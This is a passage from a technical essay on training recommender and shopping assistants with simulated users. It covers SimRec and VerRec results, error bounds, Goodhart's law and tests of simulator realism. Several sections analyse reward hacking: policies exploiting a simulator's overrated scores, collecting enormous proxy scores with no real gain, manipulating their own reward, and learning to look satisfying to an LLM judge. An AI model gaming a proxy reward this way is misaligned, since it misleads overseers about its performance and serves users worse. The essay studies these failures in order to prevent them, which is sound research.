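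Dividing by the standard deviation gives the tiny bonuses full influence whenever nothing else separates the sessions. If one session in eight finds the right product and the rewards are otherwise equal, its advantage is about 2.65. If all eight fail but one opens a product page and earns an extra 0.01, its advantage is also about 2.65. This effect may explain a surprising result on ESCI, where removing the tool bonuses had lowered NDCG by 6.9 points after 500 training steps, as much as removing the reward for the final hit. It also means that some of what the assistant learns comes from the designers' rules rather than from data about people.

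In a large catalogue, search results rarely include the right product, and an assistant can't learn to pick it from a list that never contains it. SimRec therefore uses *target injection* during training. If the right product is missing from the 20 visible results after at least two user turns, the program inserts it at a random position. The inserted product doesn't count towards the retrieval score, and injection is off during testing. About 24% of training sessions included an injection. SimRec's developers acknowledge the mismatch between training and use. Injection also gives the assistant a reason to wait, because its chance of seeing the right product goes up after the second user turn and the length penalty starts only after the fourth.

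### What SimRec gained

Neither dataset records a person accepting or rejecting SimRec's recommendations. *Some Practice for Improving the Search Results of E-commerce* (2022) describes ESCI as customers' queries with products that human annotators labelled for relevance, so its correct answers are judgements rather than purchases. Amazon C4 starts from real customers' reviews, which ChatGPT rewrote as requests. For the same salt gun, the C4 request describes someone who wants to get rid of stink bugs, ants, flies and spiders and feel less scared. Hou and colleagues found that language models' results on C4 correlate strongly with their results on real requests from Reddit, which makes C4 a reasonable test of search.

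The table gives NDCG@100, which covers the top 100 search results, and Hit@1, the percentage of sessions with a correct final recommendation. The NDCG scores are multiplied by 100.

| System | ESCI, NDCG@100 | ESCI, Hit@1 | Amazon C4, NDCG@100 | Amazon C4, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine alone | 32.62 | 19.98 | 19.80 | 6.45 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 32.23 | 21.20 | 22.94 | 8.30 |
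| SimRec | 35.42 | 24.08 | 24.72 | 9.76 |
| SimRec with self-play | 34.72 | 22.42 | 19.77 | 7.14 |
| GLM-5.1, untrained | 34.99 | 36.96 | 24.61 | 16.09 |
| Kimi-K2.6, untrained | 34.50 | 40.40 | 22.69 | 16.26 |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 are far larger models that use the same tools without SimRec's training. The small trained model is slightly better than them at search but much worse at choosing the right product from its results. Choosing well matters more to a shopper than searching well, because the shopper receives a recommendation rather than a list of 100 results. NDCG also favours an assistant that searches more often, because it counts only the best search in each session. On the Amazon requests, SimRec made 2.50 searches per session, compared with 1.83 before training.

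Most of the improvement on ESCI came after a rejection. Training raised the share of correct first recommendations from 19.64% to 20.64%, and the share of correct final ones from 21.20% to 24.08%. This fits the claim that the assistant learned to use feedback. However, it still recovered from only 4.3% of its initial misses, up from 1.9% before training. On Amazon C4, disabling the feedback lowered NDCG from 24.72 to 22.14 and Hit@1 from 9.76 to 8.06.

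It is less clear that simulated feedback is better than a reward from labels alone. When SimRec's developers ran Rec-R1 for comparison, it scored 18.04 on Amazon C4. Lin, Wang and Qian's own paper on Rec-R1 reports scores from 23.10 to 27.40 in the four product categories, using a search engine trained on Amazon data. Those scores beat SimRec's in three of the four. The comparison is uneven because the search engines differ, but it leaves open how much of SimRec's advantage over Rec-R1 comes from the simulated shopper.

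Even with the simulator removed from the reward, the results still depend on it. SimRec's NDCG on ESCI was 36.93 with GLM-5.1 as the simulated shopper and 34.41 with Kimi-K2.6. That 2.5-point difference is large compared with the 3.2 points gained from training. The final test also uses a simulated shopper. The program checks the last recommendation against real labels, but the conversation leading up to it is artificial, and a real shopper might answer "no" and leave.

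In the self-play version, one model plays both the assistant and the shopper, and training adjusts both roles to produce successful recommendations. This removes the need for a second model and nearly matched the standard version on ESCI, but it did worse than the untrained assistant on Amazon C4. Self-play also teaches the simulated shopper to write replies that help the assistant succeed, whereas real shoppers may be vague or change their minds.

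### VerRec's second attempts

VerRec, which a team from Tencent and two universities describe in *More Than a Score*, uses simulated opinions differently. Its policy predicts a user's next purchase from earlier ones, and the simulated user helps it make a better second guess during training:

1. The policy reads the user's history and proposes eight products.
2. For each product, an LLM writes the rating from 1 to 5 and the review that this user would probably give. It works from summaries of the user's ten latest reviews and of ten reviews of the product by other people.
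3. The policy reads the rating and review and proposes another product.
4. The program scores all sixteen proposals, and GRPO updates the policy.

In the team's example, a reader has bought *The Hobbit*, two Harry Potter books and other fantasy adventures. The policy first proposes *Twilight*. The simulated reader gives it 2 out of 5 and asks for "less romance and more adventure". The policy then proposes *The Lightning Thief*.

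The simulated 2 out of 5 does not enter the reward. For a proposal y, the rule-based reward depends only on the next product in the user's real history:

r_rule(y) = 1 if y is that product, and 0 otherwise

A second term penalises wrong proposals according to how strongly the policy favours them. The program ranks all the proposals by the probability that the policy gives them without the review, with ρ = 1 for the most likely. Each wrong proposal has a weight w(y) = 1/log(ρ + 1), and the right product has a weight of 0. Then

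r_rank(y) = −w(y) / (sum of all the weights)

and the full reward is r_rule + r_rank. If the simulated reader had loved *Twilight*, its reward would have been the same.

During training, VerRec treats the second proposal as a response to the original history alone, without the review. This makes a successful second proposal more likely to come first in future, and the trained recommender works without the simulator. The policy may initially have given such a product a very low probability, so VerRec gives unlikely second proposals extra weight in the update.

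The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Amazon data and tested it on later purchases. The table shows how often the right product was among the top ten recommendations, averaged over five runs. The middle row gives results for MiniOneRec, a similar method that uses reinforcement learning without simulated reviews.

| Training | Phones | Baby products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 4.62% | 2.34% | 5.67% |
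| Reinforcement learning without reviews | 4.77% | 2.47% | 5.87% |
| VerRec | 5.25% | 2.79% | 6.23% |

The absolute gains are small, but they appear on all three datasets, and the test uses recorded purchases rather than a simulated user. VerRec took 1.47 times as long to train as the version without reviews, but that version needed about 1.9 times as many training steps to reach the same reward. The reviews may therefore have saved time overall.

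The team also varied the feedback on the phone data while keeping the reward the same. Replacing the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as giving no feedback. Reviews written for a different user did worse than no feedback, as did reviews from another simulator, MGFRec, whose ratings were off by 1.30 stars on average, compared with 0.83 for VerRec's. A bad simulator can therefore do harm even when it doesn't affect the reward, probably because half the policy's attempts are based on poor feedback. Training only on the second attempts also gave worse results.

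### Four films scored two ways

SUBER uses the simulated opinion as the reward, but neither team trained a version that does this, so their experiments don't directly compare the two uses of a simulator. A small calculation with the imaginary film service shows the difference.

The policy proposes a festival prize-winner and a comedy. The simulated viewer gives the prize-winner a 9 and praises its seriousness, and gives the comedy a 3 and asks for something tense. Following this feedback, the policy proposes a historical drama and a thriller. The simulator would give the drama a 4 and the thriller an 8. In the logs, the real viewer watched the thriller next, and would have given the prize-winner only a 3. Before the update, the policy gives the prize-winner the highest probability, followed by the comedy, the drama and the thriller.

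| Film | Simulated rating | Advantage if the rating is the reward | VerRec reward | Advantage with the VerRec reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-winner | 9 | +1.18 | −0.47 | −0.80 |
| Comedy | 3 | −1.18 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| Historical drama | 4 | −0.78 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Thriller | 8 | +0.78 | 1.00 | +1.71 |

If the rating is the reward, the first update makes both the prize-winner and the thriller more likely. Once these two fill the group, the average rating is between 8 and 9, so the thriller's advantage becomes negative and the policy shifts to prize-winners. With VerRec's reward, the policy moves towards the thriller from the start, and the prize-winner's probability falls the most because the policy had favoured it.

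In SimRec, the four films would be the final recommendations of four separate sessions. Only the session ending with the thriller earns the point for a hit, so if the sessions are otherwise equal, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The simulator's praise might lead an assistant to spend several turns on prize-winners, but those turns would earn no point for a hit.

Overrating of this kind is a realistic concern. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a systematic positive bias in LLM simulators, which accept unrealistically many recommendations and favour popular items.

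### Good items that count as wrong

Lin, Wang and Qian write that their method "directly optimizes the true recommendation objective". This is an overstatement, because a logged choice is still a proxy. It shows what someone picked from the items on offer, which may not be what they would have liked best.

Suppose the real viewer would have given the historical drama a 9, but the old recommender never showed it. The log contains only the thriller, so the drama receives a negative advantage, as the comedy does. VerRec's ranking penalty can make this worse. If the policy correctly predicts that the drama suits this viewer and ranks it first, the drama receives the largest penalty of any item counted as wrong. A simulator that correctly predicted the drama's appeal could suggest it, but training on this reward would teach the policy to ignore the suggestion.

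When the logged film is not among the four proposals, all four count as wrong, but the ranking penalty still separates them. The proposal the policy rates most likely gets an advantage of −1.64 and the least likely gets +0.95, although the log contains no evidence that the viewer would prefer the least likely one. Such groups are probably common, because even after training, VerRec's top 20 recommendations contained the right phone product only 7.3% of the time. The penalty may encourage useful exploration, but in these groups it doesn't reflect anything the user did.

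The next item is also a noisy target. Lin, Wang and Qian point out that the link between past and future purchases may be weak. Someone who has watched three thrillers might choose a cartoon because a child is visiting, and the reward would count every recommended thriller as a mistake. Annotated data such as ESCI avoid this problem, since people judge whether a product fits the request. However, for each query, annotators judged at most 40 of the roughly 1.4 million products in the catalogue, so a suitable product they never saw still counts as wrong.

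*Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) warns that language models may have memorised recommendation datasets, so a good test score may partly reflect recall. This risk applies to public records but not to private logs. In VerRec's main comparison, both methods start from the same trained model, so memorisation should have a limited effect on the difference between their scores. The risk is larger for SimRec because its simulator also takes part in the test. If the simulator has memorised which product belongs to a request, it could hint at that product even when the prompt does not include it.

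The reward also scores only a single item, so it leaves out the delayed benefit of the comedy break. If the old recommender showed only thrillers, the next film in every log is another thriller. A policy trained to match those logs gets the full reward for the third thriller and is penalised for the comedy, so it learns the sequence worth 18 instead of the one worth 31.

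## What theory says about optimising against an imperfect simulator

A designer who wants a policy to learn delayed benefits that aren't in the logs has to rely at least partly on simulated sessions. Theory describes how much damage a given amount of simulator error can do and which kinds of error do the most damage, but not how wrong a particular simulator is.

### How errors add up over a session

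Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a limit on how far a policy's simulated return can differ from its real one. They were working on chat assistants, which they also trained and tested in dialogue experiments, but the result holds for any session with a fixed number of steps:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i)δᵢ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, H − 1

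- **J(π)** and **Ĵ(π)** are the policy's average returns with real and simulated users.
- **H** is the number of steps, here recommendations. If a user leaves early, the remaining rewards are zero.
- **R_max** is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring.
- **δᵢ** is the simulator's average error at step i. In each situation, it adds up the differences between the real and predicted probabilities of the user's possible reactions.

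Suppose 30% of real viewers close the app after a third thriller and the simulator predicts 25%. The probabilities of leaving and of staying are each off by 0.05, which adds up to an error of 0.1. The error reaches its maximum of 2 when the simulator predicts only reactions that never happen.

The proof has four steps:

1. Real and simulated sessions start from the same situation, so at first there is no difference between them.
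2. Each simulated reaction adds at most δᵢ to the difference between real and simulated histories. Earlier differences carry over but don't grow by themselves, because the same rule of behaviour applied to two groups can't make them less alike.
3. After the reaction at step i, the total difference is therefore at most δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δᵢ, and the average reward at that step can be wrong by at most R_max times this total.
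4. Adding up the steps, δ₀ affects all H rewards, δ₁ affects H − 1 of them, and the last error affects only one. This gives the factor H − i.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1 at every step, five recommendations give a bound of 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5, out of a possible return of 5. Twenty recommendations give 0.1 × 210 = 21, which is more than the highest possible return of 20, so the bound does not constrain the real return.

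Wang and colleagues prove that the damage from simulator errors grows no faster than the square of the session's length, though they conclude that it grows at that rate. Part of the growth in this limit comes from the method of proof, which counts another 5% of sessions as misdirected at every step, including sessions that have already gone wrong.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this double counting by tracking the share of sessions in which real and simulated users still agree. In the example, that share falls by at most 5% per step, so at least 36% of sessions still agree after twenty steps. If a wrong reaction also affects the reward at the same step, the real and simulated returns differ by at most about 0.7 for five recommendations and 7.8 for twenty. The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because some cases reach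 it. If every real viewer watches all twenty films and gives each a 1, while 5% of the remaining simulated viewers leave at every step, the returns are 20 and 12.2, a difference of 7.8.

However, the tighter bound requires the error to stay below 0.1 in every situation, including those no user has ever been in. Wang and colleagues' result uses only the average error over the situations that the policy reaches.

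Their bound also assumes that the correct reward follows from the user's reaction. When the simulator issues the reward itself, as in SUBER, its scoring errors come on top. If εᵢ is the average size of the scoring error at step i, the bound becomes

R_max · Σ (H − i)δᵢ + Σ εᵢ

The second sum has no factor H − i, because a scoring error affects only its own step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as less severe. It also notes that some methods keep simulated sessions below about ten steps to limit the build-up of wrong reactions. In the film service, though, scoring errors were enough to produce a bad policy. The simulator correctly predicted that the viewer would watch all five prize-winners, but it overrated each by 6 points. These errors add up to 30 points, which is the entire gap between the simulated return of 45 and the real return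 of 15.

### Accuracy on logs and accuracy after training

The most important part of the bound is the average inside δ. It covers the situations the new policy reaches with real users, whereas a test on logs covers those the old policy reached.

Suppose the simulator is right about every film except prize-winners. It predicts that everyone stays after watching one, but half of real viewers leave, so its error for these films is 1. If the old policy showed a prize-winner in one slot out of a hundred, the average error on the logs is 0.01, and the bound for five recommendations is 0.15. With the same simulator, a new policy that shows only prize-winners has an error of 1 at the first step. That step alone adds 5 to the bound, equal to the highest possible return.

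The survey describes a second version of the bound that makes this explicit. One term is the simulator's error on the logged data, and the other is the distance between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. Better predictions on the logs reduce only the first term.

Fine-tuning a simulator to imitate recorded human conversations reduces its error on those conversations, but a policy trained on the simulator may lead users into different ones. Wang and colleagues list no remaining limitation for such a policy, but their theorem doesn't rule this one out.

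The bound so far concerns a single policy, while training chooses among many. Let π* be the policy that is best for real users and π̂ the one with the highest simulated return. The loss from deploying π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher simulated return than π̂. As Lobel and Parr show, the loss is therefore at most the sum of two gaps between real and simulated return, one for π* and one for π̂. In the film service, the comedy break earns 31 from both real and simulated viewers, so its gap is 0. The gap for prize-winners is 30, so the loss can be at most 30. The actual loss is 31 − 15 = 16.

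Errors on all other policies drop out of the formula, but the error on π̂ may still be large. Training picks π̂ because its simulated return is high, and a large error in a policy's favour can make its simulated return high.

### The error in the highest score

This selection effect appears even if the simulator has no bias. Suppose a service has 100 films whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each film's simulated score is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The service recommends the film with the highest score.

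On average, that film's score is about 3.55 but its true value is only 1.77. The best film in the catalogue has an average true value of about 2.51, which is the mean of the highest of 100 draws from this distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. Since value and error vary equally, half of a high score is error on average.

The simulator's score for the chosen film is therefore twice the film's true value to the viewer. The choice is still far better than a random film, which has an average value of 0. Searching more films also continues to help the viewer, although it widens the gap between score and true value. With 10,000 films, the top score averages about 5.45 and the true value 2.72.

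If each simulated rating has a fresh random error, averaging several ratings of the same film helps too. With four ratings per film, the true value of the chosen film rises from 1.77 to about 2.24. For errors of this sort, *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends a Bayesian correction, which shrinks less reliable scores more. This can change the order of the films when reliability varies. A film with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one with a score of 2.4 and an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.92 and moves ahead.

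Selection becomes much more harmful if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose one of the 100 films, chosen at random, has an extra error of 10. That film will almost always get the highest score, but its true value will average 0 because it was chosen at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and that only outputs scoring above a threshold are selected. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit if the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no maximum. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, the average falls back to that of an unselected output, because an enormous score nearly always comes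 from an enormous error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result is even worse for some error distributions. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top scores.

Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty, which SimRec and many other systems use to keep a policy close to a reference version. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward, with almost no KL divergence from the reference and no gain in true value, by occasionally choosing items with enormous scores. For example, showing an item with a score of one million once in 10,000 recommendations raises the average score by 100 but leaves nearly all the policy's behaviour unchanged.

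Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this outcome, so a simulator that gives ratings from 1 to 10 avoids it. A reward based on spending or minutes watched has a much higher ceiling and needs more care. They also looked at two reward models for chatbots and found scores consistent with light tails, although this doesn't settle the question for user simulators. Their favourable result also requires errors to be independent of true value, which they think is unlikely in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without this assumption.

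A limited scale doesn't protect against systematic errors, which affect a whole class of items. Suppose 20 of the 100 films are prize-winners and the simulator adds 3 points to each of them, on top of the random errors. The film it rates highest is then nearly always a prize-winner, and that film's true value averages about 1.3 instead of 1.77. Averaging more ratings from the same simulator can't remove the extra points, since every rating of a prize-winner includes them. In a longer session, the policy can collect the extra points again with every recommendation.

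### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

The 100-film example illustrates *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. It occurs whenever a film service's top recommendation turns out a little worse than predicted. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some error to select for.

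In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the service's logs never contain more than two thrillers in a row. A simulator trained on them may predict that a viewer will like a fourth and fifth nearly as much as the second, when the real viewer leaves after three. The relationship may have been more complicated all along, with boredom too slight to show up in short runs, or it may change suddenly when a tired viewer closes the app. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

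*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal, but raising the proxy doesn't improve the goal. People watch for longer when they enjoy a film, so minutes watched may predict satisfaction quite well in the logs. But a recommender rewarded for minutes watched can choose three-hour films without making viewers more satisfied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

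In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. A distributor who knows that an LLM supplies the training ratings could fill a film's description with phrases that the LLM responds to, and the policy would learn to recommend that film. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term for a policy that actively manipulates its own reward. According to the paper, the models it tested were too weak to do this, and the curves it measured might not hold for more capable systems.

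These forms often occur together but call for different remedies. Collecting more ratings from the same simulator reduces random error, which helps with the regressional form. The service needs data on long runs of thrillers to learn how viewers react to a fifth one. To find out whether minutes watched cause satisfaction, it has to vary film length and ask viewers how satisfied they are.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

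In the film service, training first improved the real return and then ruined it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy is a point in space. These frequencies can't be negative and must add up correctly, so the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's return is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward. The true reward and the proxy reward each define a direction in which return rises fastest, and the angle between these directions measures how much the rewards differ.

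If we ignore boredom, a policy for the film service is the share of recommendations given to each of three types of film. Real viewers rate thrillers 8, comedies 3 and prize-winners 3. The simulator gives the same ratings, except that it rates prize-winners 9. Training starts with mostly comedies and always changes the shares in the direction that raises the simulated rating fastest.

| Stage | Thrillers | Prize-winners | Comedies | Simulated rating | Real rating |
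|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 60% | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| No comedies left | 42% | 58% | 0% | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 9.0 | 3.0 |

At first, both thrillers and prize-winners replace comedies, and the extra thrillers please real viewers. When the comedies run out, the policy reaches a boundary in the geometric picture and has to move along it. The simulated rating can then rise only if prize-winners, rated 9 by the simulator, replace thrillers, rated 8. Each such replacement lowers real viewers' rating by 5 points.

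Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can start to fall whenever a policy reaches a wall. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the walls, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the first wall. Each wall then deflects the policy from the direction that most increases the proxy, and the new direction may lower the true reward. After each wall, the same amount of change in behaviour also brings less proxy reward, and the true reward is more likely to fall.

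This leads to a rule for stopping early. The designer assumes an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards and stops training as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (change in the policy) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

In the example, the steepest gain is about 4.5 rating points per unit of distance between policies, and the true angle is about 69 degrees. With θ set to this angle, the threshold is 0.93 × 4.5 ≈ 4.2. The first stretch gains 4.5 per unit, so training continues. The second would gain only 0.7 per unit, so training stops when the policy has no comedies left, with a real rating of 5.1. The rule prevents the fall to 3.0 but misses the best policy, which would show only thrillers and earn an 8.

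The guarantee depends on θ being a true upper limit. If the designer assumes too small an angle, the rule may give no protection. In the example, a limit of 5 degrees would let training run to the end. The rule also needs a good estimate of how often the policy reaches each state, which can take a lot of resources in a large system. The proof that the rule picks the best stopping point for the worst case assumes that the gain per unit of change keeps falling during training. If it doesn't, training may stop at a worse point, but the rule still protects against a fall.

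A more serious restriction for user simulators is that Karwowski and colleagues assume only the reward is wrong and the model of what happens next is correct. The rule can therefore allow for a simulator that overrates prize-winners, but not for one whose viewers never tire of thrillers, because the policy would then visit states at different rates with real users than with simulated ones.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it can't be applied to recommenders. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

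### Penalties for unfamiliar recommendations

Early stopping requires a limit on how much the proxy and true rewards disagree anywhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only a known correlation between them under a reference policy, such as the recommender already in use. Its method subtracts from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the new policy's states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. If the penalty is large enough, an improvement in the penalised score guarantees an improvement in the true reward.

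The penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which is calculated by squaring each new frequency, dividing by the old one, adding up the results and subtracting 1. If the old policy showed prize-winners 1% of the time, raising this to 2% gives a divergence of about 0.01, while showing only prize-winners gives 99. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so it is about a hundred times larger for the second change.

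If the old policy never showed a prize-winner, the divergence is infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain why in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train a policy for the worst true reward consistent with the known correlation. The correlation provides no information about a recommendation that the reference policy never made, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee covers only policies restricted to recommendations that the reference policy sometimes made.

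*Pessimism* applies the same caution to individual recommendations. It lowers the simulated reward wherever the simulator is uncertain:

r̃ = r̂ − λp

Here r̂ is the simulated reward, p measures the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models on the same logs and check how much their predictions differ.

Suppose the film service's old policy showed only thrillers, and the penalty is 6 points for every film in an unfamiliar sequence. All five prize-winners are unfamiliar, so their simulated return drops from 45 to 15, which happens to be their real value. In the comedy break, the comedy and the two thrillers after it are unfamiliar, so its return drops from 31 to 13. The thrillers-only policy, still at 18, now ranks first. Pessimism rules out the harmful policy, but it also rules out the comedy break, the improvement that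 made simulation worthwhile.

*Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formal guarantee behind pessimism. If every policy's total penalty is at least as large as the gap between its simulated and real return, the trained policy earns at least J(π) − 2 × (total penalty of π) for every policy π. The thrillers-only policy has no penalty, so it guarantees the trained policy a real return of at least 18. The comedy-break policy gives a bound of 31 − 36 = −5, which is no use. The condition is hard to check because measuring the gap requires real users. A penalty based on disagreement between models can also be too small, since models trained on the same logs may share an error.

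Pessimism also tends to favour popular items. The logs contain many reactions to popular items and few to rare ones, so predictions for rare items are usually less certain and receive larger penalties. The policy then recommends the items the old system showed most, and they get even more exposure if the service later trains on the new logs. Gao and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

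They measured it with KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 people watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos. The reward was the share of each video that the person watched. The last column of the table gives the proportion of recommendations from the largest categories, which together contain 80% of the training items.

| Training | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Largest categories |
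|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| Uncertainty penalty and variety bonus | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The penalty improved individual recommendations but made them less varied, and sessions became shorter. The difference in total reward between the first two rows is within the variation of the results. On a second dataset, KuaiRand, the penalty raised the share of the largest categories only from 31% to 34% and left total reward unchanged. The evidence that the penalty makes recommendations less varied is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers total reward.

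The harm from narrowing also depends on the test's design. Gao and colleagues programmed sessions to end when a category came up again within a few recommendations, so repetition was bound to shorten them. They justify this rule with logs from a video service and a music service, where people with more repetitive sessions were less likely to return the next day, even among people who were about equally active. This correlation doesn't establish that repetition drove people away, because those who were losing interest for other reasons may also have watched or listened to a narrower selection.

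Their proposed remedy, the variety bonus in the last row, rewards the policy for reaching situations in which the old recommender had shown many different items, since the logs contain more information about users' tastes there. It can't help where the old recommender always showed the same few items. *ROLeR* (2024) changes the uncertainty measure instead, because models that predict rewards badly may also give inaccurate estimates of their own uncertainty. Its penalty is the average distance between a user and the most similar other users in the data. Since this depends on the user and not on the item, it doesn't directly push recommendations towards popular items, but it also can't single out individual items that the simulator overrates.

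## How simulated users differ from real ones

The only way to find out how often a particular simulator predicts the wrong reaction is to compare it with real people. Researchers usually give people and simulators the same task and compare what they do. Some instead check whether a simulator reproduces the results of past A/B tests.

Comparisons from 2024 found some basic faults in simulated users. Zhu and colleagues measured how often simulators revealed the right answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, Yoon and colleagues found that simulated users as a group did not match real users' behaviour statistically, and that they leaned towards positive opinions unless the prompt told them to be picky. Later studies collected more human data and tested how simulators respond to systems that are new to them.

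### Shopping with a good and a bad assistant

For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google (2026) recorded 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and an assistant that recommends clothes. Each participant received four tasks, such as finding shoes, and shopped as if for themselves. At every turn, the assistant wrote a reply and showed a row of products. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

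About 80% of tasks went at random to a good version of the assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one. The bad version was prompted to be unhelpful, confusing and prone to tangents, and its search engine used only part of the information about each product. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good version and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The effect on what people accepted was less clear, as the share who accepted a recommendation fell by 10.8%, which was not statistically significant.

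The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt with a shopping goal and some advice, such as to quit if it got too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was a model fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator then held 300 conversations with each assistant, and the researchers applied three tests.

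The first test compares statistics such as the number of turns, the length of messages and how often users reject a recommendation. On most measures, the two simulators that used human conversations were closer to people than the prompted one was, but most of the remaining differences were statistically significant. Separate groups of human participants did not differ significantly from one another, so ordinary variation between people doesn't explain the gap.

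In the second test, a classifier learns to tell human conversations from simulated ones. It reached an accuracy of 0.99 and gave simulated conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human. A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words reached 0.92, so much of the difference is vocabulary, and the simulators are less unrealistic than the first result suggests. Vocabulary is absent from the data of a recommender that receives only clicks or ratings, but a conversational recommender could learn to depend on it.

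How well the classifier detects simulated conversations also depends on which simulator it was trained on. When trained on conversations from the prompted simulator alone, it detected only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations, but when trained on the fine-tuned simulator's alone, it detected 96% of the prompted simulator's. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the most obvious signs of a simulator and left subtler ones.

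The third test, which Meshi and colleagues call counterfactual validation, matters most for training, because a policy in training will show users things the old system never did. They gave the simulators only human conversations with the good assistant, then had the simulators talk to the bad one. Both simulators that used human data became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically. The simulator that looks up similar conversations also adapted to the reverse change, from bad to good, but there were too few conversations with the bad assistant to fine-tune a model for that test.

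This is encouraging, but both assistants behaved as their designers intended. A policy trained for thousands of rounds on a simulator's feedback may behave differently from both. Meshi and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of bad assistant, and that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be for training.

Simulated shoppers don't fill in a questionnaire about their feelings, so in these tests an LLM judge rates their frustration from the conversation. The researchers checked such ratings against human participants' own reports using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of scores put every pair of cases in the same order, 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and −1 if they always disagree. The τ between the judge's scores and the participants' was about 0.17 for both satisfaction and frustration. If there are no ties, the judge put about 58% of pairs in the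 same order as the participants did.

Human observers who read the same conversations agreed with the shoppers no better than the LLM judge did, at 0.16 for satisfaction and 0.12 for frustration. The observers agreed much more with the judge, at 0.58 and 0.49. A stronger judge may not help much, because a transcript contains little evidence of how the shopper felt. A policy rewarded by such a judge learns to hold conversations that look satisfying to an outsider. The judge's average ratings were more useful, because they correctly placed the good assistant above the bad one, although they exaggerated the difference.

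### Customers who make the agent's job easier

The broadest comparison concerns customer service, not recommendation. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an LLM normally plays an airline or shop customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, in 165 tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving three human conversations per task. Then 31 simulators played the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

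The researchers combined the results in a User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

- **D1** covers communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- **D2** covers how much information the customer gives at a time.
- **D3** covers clarification, including how often the customer sounds unsure.
- **D4** covers reactions when things go wrong, such as blaming the agent or trying another approach.
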